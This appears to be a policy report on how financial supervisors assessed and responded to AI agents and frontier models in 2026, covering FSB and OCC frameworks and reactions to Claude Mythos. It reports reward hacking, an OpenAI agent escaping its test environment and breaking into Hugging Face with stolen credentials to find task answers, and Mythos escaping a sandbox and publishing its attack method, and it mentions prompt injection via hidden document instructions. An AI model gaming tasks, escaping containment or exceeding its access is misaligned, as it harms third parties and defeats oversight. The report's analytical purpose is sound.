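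In one example from the June draft, a large international bank built an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. Fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to reduce fraud losses by more than 20 percent in a year. The bank is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the figures or tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. If the bank removed the analysts, a bad rule could block thousands of genuine payments before anyone noticed. The risk rating should then rise under use-based assessment, even though the model would be the same.

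### When an agent has to ask

An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. The FSB considered it impractical for people to monitor all these decisions in real time as firms use more agents. A firm can instead decide in advance when an agent must stop and ask for approval. The draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a set size, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

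The FSB strengthened this part in October. It said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for approval and that more intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported. The intensity of oversight also depends on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Firms decide where to set the triggers.

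It is hard to decide which of an agent's actions should require human approval. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the bank requires approval for any payment above $10,000. An agent that has to settle a $50,000 invoice by Friday could split it into five payments of $10,000. The bank therefore also needs a trigger for the day's total, another for new payees, and perhaps one for unfamiliar tools. But if the triggers are too sensitive, a reviewer who receives four hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

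In the June draft, the FSB also suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped this idea in the final version and instead told firms that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as quoted by CNA. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents generally because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. The new wording suggests that it dropped the comparison with employees because agents reason differently from people.

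Personnel controls assume that employees understand some things without being told. A clerk who has to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday knows that deleting them doesn't count and could get them fired. An agent may delete them because that is the quickest way to empty the queue. The draft called this reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without achieving what its owner wanted. An employee's record is also a reasonable guide to how they will behave next month. But the final report warned that agents can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

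Comparing AI agents to new colleagues had some value. Banks have always limited how much a junior employee can sign for, and approval triggers limit agents in a similar way. But managers who made this comparison might have expected an agent to use common sense in situations its instructions didn't cover.

The FSB's draft described how advanced AI models could find and exploit software flaws on their own, but most of its advice was about other problems. When the FSB (2026) announced the draft, Ho Hern Shin, the Singaporean official who led the work, said that recent developments in frontier models showed how quickly AI capabilities evolve. According to Orrick (2026), however, the FSB did not develop the practices in the draft to address the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help firms respond.

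### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued Bulletin 2026-54 with a framework for examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The framework covers generative AI and agents in ordinary banking, including quite simple agents, although the term suggests the most powerful models. It gives examiners guidance on both technologies, which the OCC and the other federal bank supervisors had left out of their revised model risk guidance in April.

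The OCC arranged the framework under six pillars, which National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describe:

1. Purpose: what the bank has authorised the system to do, and which data and other systems it can reach.
2. Risk: what would happen if the system's output or actions were wrong.
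3. Control: the safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions.
4. Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
5. Resilience: whether the bank could detect, contain and recover from a failure while keeping critical services running.
6. Assurance: the evidence that controls still work, from tests, audits and checks on suppliers.

These pillars contain 16 components, most of them familiar to bank examiners, such as privacy, data governance, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC added several considerations specific to AI. It recognised that a system can run normally in a technical sense while doing the wrong thing. For example, a refund model could give away a British bank's money without breaching operational resilience rules. Suggested safeguards include limits on how fast an agent can act, a switch to stop it, and a tested way to keep operating without it.

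The OCC also gave examiners four illustrative tiers for rating individual uses. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes them with examples.

| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some or full autonomy; effects are large and hard to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it and can step in | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
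| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; effects are reversible | Document summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, general coding help |

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that the ratings take into account: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, such as whether the bank built or bought the system. Only explainability and provenance have much to do with the model itself, and neither measures how capable it is.

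Under this method, general coding help is in Tier 4, but help with changing a bank's internal code or accessing its data is in Tier 2. The same tool can do both, and a bank can move it between tiers by changing its permissions. In a capability test for cyber risk, by contrast, assessors would look at how well the model writes and takes apart code, regardless of which bank department had bought it.

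A bank can also lower a rating by putting a person in charge of approvals, which creates an incentive to do so in name only. The OCC anticipated this in its framework, under which reviewers need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action. It warns against reducing their role to "a nominal click", as Crowell & Moring report. An examiner might learn more from how many actions the reviewer rejected last month than from the job description.

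### No separate category and no new expectations

The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk or require banks to adopt a separate AI risk appetite, a statement of how much AI risk a bank will accept, Schroeder reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. An AI system that misstates an interest rate to a customer creates a compliance problem, while one that misjudges borrowers creates a credit problem. Staff who already manage those risks know the relevant law and the likely damage better than a new AI department would. However, several departments may each see a small problem with the same model without anyone assessing the combined risk. Listing all AI uses in one inventory would help without creating a new risk category.

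The framework creates no legal requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. In practice they probably will, because a bank that knows an examiner's questions will prepare answers to them. Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised banks within two days of the framework's release to list their AI uses and consider the consequences of each.

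Still, examiners have less leverage than before. New OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation standards for a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory finding, took effect on 2 November, two days before the bulletin. Examiners can now issue one only for an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring point out that a departure from the AI framework is not enough by itself. An examiner might therefore criticise a bank's poor control over a payment agent but be unable to issue a formal finding until the weakness threatened serious losses or led to a legal breach.

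### Singapore and Canada

Canada and Singapore chose similar methods but addressed their expectations to firms. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk management in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI and machine learning within the general rules for models, so Canadian banks will not have the gap that American banks had between April and November 2026. Each institution rates its models' risk based on factors such as business purpose, autonomy and effects on customers, and applies stricter controls to higher-risk models.

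The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Firms would have twelve months to adjust once the guidelines are final. They would list their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The complexity rating takes some account of the model itself, but a complex model is not necessarily dangerous. The proposal resembles the FSB's practices, which is unsurprising because Ho is a deputy managing director of the authority.

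### Three systems in two orders

A bank might use three AI systems. In the first, a frontier model drafts internal memos, which an employee reads before anyone relies on them. In the second, the same model moves money between customers' accounts without asking for approval. The third is a simple agent that follows fixed rules and moves customers' money with the same limits and permissions as the second.

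| System | Rank by capability | Rank by use | Likely OCC tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model drafting memos | Joint first | Third | 4, or 3 if the memos support lending decisions |
| Frontier model moving customers' money | Joint first | First | 1 |
| Simple agent moving customers' money | Third | Second | 1 |

Under capability-based assessment, the two uses of the frontier model rank equally because the model is the same. If it can find and exploit unknown software flaws, it can do so whichever department uses it. The simple agent ranks last because it can only follow its payment rules, and an attacker who stole a copy would gain very little.

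Use-based assessment ranks the memos lowest in risk and puts the simple agent above them, because a person can correct a bad memo before it does any harm, whereas a payment to the wrong account may be gone within minutes. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC makes almost the same comparison when it says that a rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting.

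The order of the two payment systems is less certain. The frontier model ranks slightly higher because its decisions are harder to explain and it may interpret an instruction in an unexpected way. If the bank required approval for each of the frontier model's payments but let the simple agent move a million dollars unchecked, the simple agent would rank higher.

Ratings under the two methods also change for different reasons. When the developer releases a much stronger version, the capability ratings of both frontier systems may rise, while their OCC tiers probably stay the same. When the bank lets the memo tool send messages to customers, the tool moves to Tier 2 or higher although the model has not changed. A supervisor with only one examiner available would be right to send that person to the payment systems, because the bank can change those systems but cannot control what the frontier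 model can do elsewhere.

### Harm from a model the bank never bought

Use-based assessment starts with a list of the AI a bank uses, so it misses models used by criminals, as the British rules on model risk do. A bank that has bought no AI would have nothing to rate, though its old payment software could be the easiest target in the country.

The OCC knew about this danger and warned in its regular risk review in May 2026 that AI was lowering the barrier for attackers and increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks on financial institutions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The November framework covers attacks on banks' own AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that trick an agent into making a payment. Its tiers do not cover attacks on ordinary software by someone else's model. This limit is reasonable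 for a document about banks' use of AI, provided examiners do not mistake a bank's low ratings for evidence that it is safe from AI.

The FSB's practice on cyber risk does better, because a bank can rehearse an AI-assisted attack even if it uses no AI. Yet the FSB's allowance for small firms suits this risk poorly. A small lender's simple uses of AI justify fewer controls over those uses, but they don't make attacks on its software less severe.

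A bank's ratings of its own uses, like its internal validation, also miss harm that builds up across many banks using the same model. The FSB listed such correlated outcomes among the risks of relying on common models, but a firm can do little about them by rating its own uses more carefully.

Finally, the quality of a use-based rating depends on how well the bank knows its own systems. Employees may use tools without permission, and suppliers may add AI functions to existing products without the bank understanding what has changed.

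### A bad loan from a harmless model

Capability-based assessment, by contrast, can miss the harm done by simple systems. Many lending systems are nowhere near the frontier. Banks score borrowers with decision trees and other fairly simple statistical methods, none of which could help anyone attack a power station. These methods can still lead banks to refuse loans unfairly if the training data reflect past prejudice, and the refusals then become part of the data for the next model.

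Passing a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, would not show that a more powerful model is a good judge of borrowers. The FSB's draft describes a regional bank that used generative AI to help prepare loans for small businesses. The tool cut the time needed for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and extracted financial data with more than 80 percent accuracy. That may be a great help to an employee who checks the figures, but it would be alarming in a system that approved loans by itself, since up to a fifth of the data might be wrong.

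Treating every use of a capable model as dangerous could push banks towards weaker models, while attackers would still have the frontier model. A capability rating can also go out of date without any new training, because an agent with new tools may be able to do things it could not do during testing.

### Using both

Combining the two assessments into a single score works poorly. If a supervisor multiplied a model's capability score by a score for its use at the bank, an attacker's model would score zero because the bank does not use it. If the supervisor took the higher of the two scores, every memo written by a frontier model would count as critical, even though controls on memos would not stop an attack.

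It makes more sense to use the two assessments for different decisions, much as the EU's AI Act puts models and uses in separate tiers. Use-based ratings can determine the controls on a bank's own systems, while capability tests can determine how severe an attack the bank prepares for and how fast it has to repair its software. For example, if tests showed that a new model could turn a published flaw into a working attack within an hour, a supervisor could shorten repair deadlines for every bank, including those that used no AI. Banks that follow the FSB's practice on cyber risk could rehearse the attack in exercises they already have.

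Use-based ratings should also reflect a model's capability. The OCC's tiers depend heavily on what a bank permits a system to do, but permissions protect the bank only if the system cannot get around them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA listed this among the incidents that had increased policymakers' concern. The FSB had warned a month earlier that agents might find new ways to evade detection. A frontier model that drafts memos on a computer connected to the bank's network is therefore somewhat riskier than its permissions suggest, unlike a simple agent with the same connection. Examiners could allow for this by adding a system's ability to evade controls to the OCC's seven factors.

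To measure that ability, bank supervisors would need test results from a developer or a safety institute, because a bank's inventory does not show it. They would need those results early enough to change an attack scenario or a repair deadline before criminals had a comparable model.

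## How financial authorities responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Six days later, the UK AI Security Institute published test results that gave bank supervisors an independent measure of how well the model could attack computer networks. By mid-May, supervisors in several countries had warned banks about frontier AI. Most told banks to take familiar measures faster, and few asked anything of the companies that build the models.

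### What the tests measured

Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos specifically to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). One of the flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that many organisations use for firewalls because it is secure, for 27 years. By 22 May, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. It had said earlier that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so it could publish few details for outsiders to check.

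The institute first gave models 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model had to find a weakness that the testers had planted in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden token. Mythos passed 68.6 percent of the expert tasks, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Adrian and colleagues give 73 percent, the figure in the institute's first report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released to the public on 23 April, scored 71.4 percent.

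The institute built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, because short tasks don't show whether it can complete many steps in the right order. In the main range, which represents a company's network, the model has to complete 32 steps without human help to reach a protected database. A human expert would probably need 14 to 20 hours. The institute gave each model ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos was the first model to finish. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded in six out of ten attempts in a later run (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026). Mythos also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on a power plant, in three out of ten attempts.

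However, no one was defending these networks. They had no realistic alarms, the model faced little penalty for being noisy, and they contained fewer machines and users than a real company's network. The UK institute concluded that such models could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once they had access. That description should not fit a large bank, and the tests don't show that Mythos could have broken into one.

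The speed of improvement was more worrying than any single score. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete reliably was doubling about every 4.7 months, compared with its earlier estimate of about eight months. In a separate test, models tried to turn 898 known flaws into working attacks. Mythos succeeded 157 times, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 15 times.

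Some critics accused Anthropic of spreading fear to draw attention to its products. The company did have that incentive, but a government body confirmed much of the ability it claimed for the model. A competitor's model matched that ability within weeks, so supervisors would have had the same problem even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 to run on Mythos, about a fifth as much on other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. These estimates assume that each model processes the same amount of text. A cheap model that usually fails would need many attempts, so a successful attack could cost much more than $50 to $100.

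### Why banks are exposed

Many banks still rely on old systems, some written in programming languages that few attackers know. This obscurity gave the systems some protection, but Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced models can read and exploit such code too. They also note that AI is less effective against bespoke software, so a bank with unusual systems may be somewhat safer than one that uses only off-the-shelf products.

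Shared software is a bigger danger for the financial system. Banks use the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source components, so one flaw can expose hundreds of banks on the same day. The IMF researchers are more concerned about the scale of this exposure than about new kinds of attack. Failures in shared systems have already spread without an attacker, as in February 2025, when an outage in the euro area's TARGET payment and settlement services disrupted core markets.

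Banks are also slow to install patches, which repair known flaws. They have good reason to be careful, since a faulty patch can stop payments as effectively as an attack. But publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is. The law firm A&O Shearman, which advises companies during cyber incidents, reports in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) that frontier models help attackers turn new patches into working attacks within hours. A bank that installs patches every second weekend could then be open to attack for most of two weeks.

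Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon which suggest that organisations were getting worse at repairing software flaws even before Mythos. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13 percent. These figures cover many industries, and banks may well do better than average.

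Defenders can use the same models. Monthly security repairs to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, and organisations reported almost 20 critical software flaws a day between 1 April and 18 May, compared with about ten a day from 2022 to 2025. Part of that increase is good news, because once a software maker has found and repaired a flaw, it is no longer a secret that attackers can exploit. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the counts depend on how much software exists and how many people examine it.

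They nonetheless think the economics may favour attackers, because a bank has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. When a bank pays to find a flaw in shared software, most of the benefit also goes to the software's other users. Banks may therefore spend too little looking for such flaws, even if each spends sensibly from its own point of view.

### From a private briefing to public letters

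American officials responded first, with Bessent and Powell briefing five bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. On 12 April, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned on American television that the global monetary system was not ready for AI cyber threats. Finance ministers and central bank governors were about to gather in Washington for the IMF's spring meetings, which probably helped the concern spread quickly. By 15 April, according to Reuters, the European Central Bank was planning to question bankers about the model.

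Australia's two main financial supervisors soon issued written warnings. On 30 April the prudential supervisor, APRA, told the industry that models such as Mythos would make cyber attacks more likely, faster and larger. In an open letter on 8 May, the conduct supervisor, ASIC, called for faster patching, fewer points of entry for attackers, and tests of whether important controls still worked. The two supervisors asked for much the same thing, and in August they jointly published a checklist for boards.

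Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued two bulletins, one on generative and agentic AI and one on frontier AI. It expected boards to receive timely information on how faster attacks could affect a firm's ability to prevent, detect and recover from them.

On 19 May, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information, identify best practices, map the cyber risks of AI models and better prepare the financial sector. A month later, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged leaders to speed up patching.

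Access to the models also became a concern. On 2 June Anthropic extended its defensive programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. The participants now included the New York Stock Exchange and the payment messaging network Swift. Ten days later, Anthropic cut off foreign users from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export control order prompted by a possible way around the safeguards. The US government lifted the order on 1 July. In June, APRA had warned of "sovereign access risk", the possibility that foreign governments' decisions could deprive Australian firms of AI services they relied on. A bank that defends itself with an American model could lose access to it at short notice, even if the developer wants to keep supplying it.

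### The British joint statement of 15 May

The Bank of England's four-page letter to ministers on 1 April contained one sentence on frontier AI. Six weeks later, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, in which they told firms to take "active steps" in five domains.

| Domain | What firms should do |
|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Make sure that boards and senior managers understand frontier AI risks; direct investment to the new threat, including systems whose makers no longer support them; consider whether insurance is adequate |
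| Vulnerabilities | Find, rank and repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk that repairs cause failures |
| Third parties | Know which outside software and services are connected to the firm's networks, including open-source software; be ready to repair many flaws that suppliers report |
| Protection | Limit access, secure networks and data, and leave attackers fewer ways in; consider automated and AI-based defences |
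| Response and recovery | Respond to disruption and recover quickly; consider the practices on cyber resilience that the authorities published in October 2025 |

The advice on vulnerabilities is the most demanding. A bank that could once repair its ten worst flaws each month might have to deal with several hundred that a supplier announced in a single week. It would need to find out which of its systems contained the flawed components, then decide which to repair first. Finding them requires good records, which are often missing for old systems. Automation helps with the volume, but it can also install a bad patch everywhere before anyone notices.

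According to a footnote, the statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations" and only reinforces existing messages. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still read it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules to frontier AI. Both descriptions are fair. The statement sets no deadline for repairs and requires no new report to supervisors, so a bank that already worked quickly had nothing more to do, but one that patched once a quarter would have struggled to justify that pace to its supervisor after 15 May.

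The authorities had clearly taken the first two steps of uptake by naming frontier AI and explaining how it threatened their own objectives. They were evasive about whether they had taken the third step, changing what they asked of firms, although acting "more quickly" is a change for most banks regardless of the footnote.

The FCA followed up on 2 September with observations from firms, again without new rules, guidance or expectations, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Firms said newer models had improved how they discovered and analysed flaws, but that results also depended on the controls and processes around a model. The FCA also found that firms were discovering vulnerabilities faster than they could respond to them.

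### Eleven jurisdictions, mostly one answer

In their September paper, Crisanto and colleagues compared how authorities in eleven jurisdictions had responded to Mythos.

| Jurisdiction | Form of response | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Letters, a speech, industry roundtables | Faster patching, tests of controls, a checklist for boards |
| Canada | Two bulletins, industry outreach | Better information for boards, stronger operational resilience |
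| European Union | European Central Bank statements and a letter to bank chiefs; a separate warning from the European Systemic Risk Board | Use existing AI tools to find even minor flaws; update resilience plans |
| Germany | Statement by the supervisor's president | Faster patching; a new division for short, targeted IT inspections |
| Hong Kong | Supervisory circular, public-private task force | Review defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed |
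| Japan | Formal request to firms, public-private working group | Short-term measures against frontier AI threats, faster patching |
| Singapore | Task force with the banks' association | Shared information and guidance |
| South Africa | Communication to the industry | Expectations on continuous monitoring and the role of boards |
| Spain | Financial stability report | Better quality control of new software, quicker response to flaws |
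| United Kingdom | Joint statement, FCA review | The five domains |
| United States | Speech and testimony by the Federal Reserve's vice chair | Regular contact with banks; review of regulatory approaches |

Financial authorities were reportedly converging on a "pragmatic response" to Claude Mythos. They relied on existing rules for cyber risk and operational resilience but wanted banks to decide, patch and recover faster. In voluntary guidance, the British industry group CMORG anticipated that repair times would shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. Most authorities also adjusted their demands to a firm's size and risk.

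The responses varied more in force than in content. Hong Kong's supervisor issued a formal circular, while the Federal Reserve, whose chair had been among the first to warn of the risks, mainly gave speeches and testimony. The US government did more outside banking supervision. A presidential order set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate how critical industries find and patch flaws, and gave eligible banks access to government security tools. The order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

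Agreement among so many authorities is only limited evidence that the response was sensible, because they all had similar powers over banks and little or none over developers, and would probably have responded similarly even if better options existed. The comparison also covers only what authorities asked for, so it doesn't show whether banks patched faster.

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF wanted authorities to go further. Their seven recommendations included testing how a long outage would affect banks' capital and liquidity, reporting incidents more consistently, and overseeing cloud and AI suppliers more closely. They also recommended international work on evaluating models for cyber skills, autonomy and potential misuse. This recommendation is closer to the summit agenda than anything in the British statement, but it was addressed to national authorities in general and was not binding.

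### An OpenAI agent at Hugging Face

In July an attack on the AI company Hugging Face gave supervisors evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known flaws into working attacks, using the same 898 tasks on which Mythos had succeeded 157 times. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to Crisanto and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model looked for the solutions instead of solving the tasks. It escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internet. It expected to find the answers at Hugging Face, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to break in.

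Hugging Face reported that the intrusion gave limited access to internal data and credentials and changed none of its public resources. It used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. No criminal was involved, and nobody had asked for the attack.

Crisanto and colleagues read the incident as preliminary evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. They cautioned that this evidence was limited because OpenAI had removed safeguards and supplied far more computing power than an ordinary customer would have. They thought the agent had pursued a narrow task in a harmful way and had not developed malicious aims of its own. The Financial Stability Board feared that banks' agents might behave in much the same way.

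Financial authorities concluded that, for financial firms, cyber risk depends on the whole system around a model, including its tools, permissions and computing power. This conclusion is useful to a bank that runs its own agents, but Hugging Face was not running the agent that attacked it. A bank in the same position could have done no more than detect the intrusion quickly and limit the damage, and a bank supervisor could not have ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests better.

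### Britain's draft guidance of November

On 19 November, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published draft guidance on cyber resilience, with comments due by 26 February 2027. The FCA had received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. The figure doesn't show how many incidents involved AI.

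The guidance would apply to banks, insurers, market infrastructure and other firms subject to the operational resilience rules, but not to British branches of overseas firms. It covers governance, risk assessment, protection, detection, recovery and testing. Firms would assess themselves against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority. They would also have to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in case an attacker had corrupted the backups.

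Like the May statement, the draft creates no new rules. LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* quotes FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi as saying, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." Unlike the May statement, the draft openly sets out detailed expectations, which the regulators plan to use in supervision and enforcement. For example, boards would receive information on backlogs of unpatched flaws, making it harder for directors to say later that they did not know. A&O Shearman describes an earlier case in which the PRA penalised a senior manager for not taking reasonable steps, because some of the supplier confirmations the manager relied on were only statements of intent.

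The regulators kept the main guidance technology-neutral and put their advice on AI in a separate paper of "effective practices", which sets no expectations and is not part of the formal consultation. They want to update this paper often because the technology changes fast, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). This is a reasonable way to avoid obsolete rules, but it gives the least force to the document that covers frontier AI most fully.

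Firms had begun to pay attention by then. In the latest survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 percent of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Sixty-four percent said awareness of frontier AI had increased management attention to patching more than to any other area of cyber resilience. More attention may not mean faster patching, and a practical test would be better evidence than a survey. The Bank plans to include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

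### A wide concern becomes a duty to defend

At Bletchley, governments worried that people would misuse frontier models and that developers would lose control of them, and they looked mainly to developers for a remedy. In this report's terms, financial authorities adapted that agenda. They kept the concern about misuse, mostly as cyber attacks on financial firms, and gave those firms the job of addressing it. They also shifted action to a later stage, since a bank usually prepares for a model that already exists, while governments at the summits wanted models tested before release.

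Loss of control nearly disappeared from the authorities' responses, although Mythos had given them a reason to consider it. During a security test, the model escaped from its restricted environment, emailed a researcher and, without being told to, published details of its attack method on public websites. Adrian and colleagues describe this in their note, but the British statement is about attackers who use models maliciously. Supervisors who addressed loss of control mainly meant a bank losing control of its own AI agents.

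A few officials also addressed the testing of frontier models before release. In July Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for stronger international coordination on such tests. Aldasoro and colleagues suggested that operators of important financial infrastructure could take part in them. These were proposals, unlike the requests to banks, which supervisors could follow up.

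There is a good case for this division of labour. Bank supervisors know banks and have legal power over them, and a well-defended bank is safer whichever model an attacker uses. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Anyone can download these models and no regulator can recall them, so even perfect control over the largest developers would give banks only a few more months to prepare.

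Basic defences also still work. In the winter of 2025–26, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal data on as many as 195 million people. Ordinary measures such as patching and changing credentials could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. A bank supervisor would probably prevent more attacks by making banks take these measures than by spending the same staff time repeating a safety institute's tests.

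But a bank can't prevent every attack. It can't repair a supplier's program until the supplier produces a patch, and repairing its own systems doesn't protect others that use the same software. Even if a bank cuts its repair time from three weeks to two days, an attacker who needs two hours can still strike before the repair is finished. The authorities' emphasis on recovery is sensible, but it means accepting that some attacks will succeed.

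A few months can also be valuable if banks use them to make repairs. Banks got some of that time in April because Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos. Only 16 days later, OpenAI publicly released a model with similar test scores, though with safeguards. Banks had no say in either decision. Adrian and colleagues call the governance of frontier AI "largely voluntary and developer-led" and don't consider it a substitute for coordinated public oversight.

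The case for this division of labour convincingly defends what supervisors asked of banks. It is much less convincing as a claim that this was enough, because the division works only if someone else oversees the developers. In the EU, the Commission has had enforcement powers over model providers since August 2026. In Britain, developers can still decline to have their models tested, and the American government has chosen to cooperate with developers rather than license them. A developer that releases a model before banks are ready breaks no British financial rule, even though a British bank that patches too slowly may have to explain itself to its supervisor.

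## Whether financial authorities can reach AI developers

At Bletchley, governments said that developers of the most capable models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Financial authorities cannot hold developers to it, because their statutes give them power over banks, insurers and markets. They can press developers indirectly through the contracts that banks sign, oversee some large suppliers directly under laws written mainly for cloud computing, and ask governments to act. By November 2026, none of this had given a bank supervisor a say in when a developer releases a model.

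### A bank's contract with its supplier

A supervisor can't give OpenAI orders, but it can require a bank to keep proper control over OpenAI as a supplier. The bank then asks for information, notice of updates and a right to audit, and the developer agrees because it wants the sale. This works well with ordinary suppliers. A company that prints bank statements will let the bank's auditors in, because the bank could easily find another printer.

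An AI developer has less reason to agree. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, so the company would lose very little if one bank left. The bank would also have few alternatives. The informal survey by members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium suggested that firms rely more on AI that runs on a supplier's computers than on models they host. Hosting a model lets a bank keep the version it tested, but a bank that rents one may have to accept the supplier's next version.

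Banks could bargain together. If every large bank refused to buy a model without a particular test report, the developer would probably write it. The consortium's members thought the work of CMORG, the industry's resilience group, was a useful start on common standards for AI suppliers. But finance is only one of many industries that buy these models, and banks that compete with each other to use AI are unlikely to keep refusing to buy for long.

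Even with an unlimited right to inspect, a bank could not reliably predict a model's behaviour from inspection alone. An auditor who visits a data centre can check the locks, the backups and the list of people with access. But the model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them how it will respond to unusual input. The bank has to run tests, and it will sensibly focus on its own use of the model. A bank that wants help with mortgage questions has no reason to test whether the same model can break into a payment network.

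Contracts also require a developer willing to sell. In the week of 25 May 2026, the European Central Bank called in the banks it supervises to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. According to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026), talks between the EU and Anthropic over European banks' access to the model had stalled by then. EU law required those banks to manage the risk but did not entitle them to use the model.

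### Direct oversight of critical third parties

A critical third party is a supplier that authorities can oversee directly, once it is designated, because so many financial firms depend on it. Britain's regime grew out of worries about cloud computing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began watching firms' dependence on outside suppliers in 2017, and concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few of them could endanger financial stability without "greater direct regulatory oversight" (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The rules bind a company only after it is designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026), and the Treasury designated no companies for the first eighteen months.

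The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, five years after the committee's conclusion. They cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury can designate more companies at any time, and the law does not limit the number.

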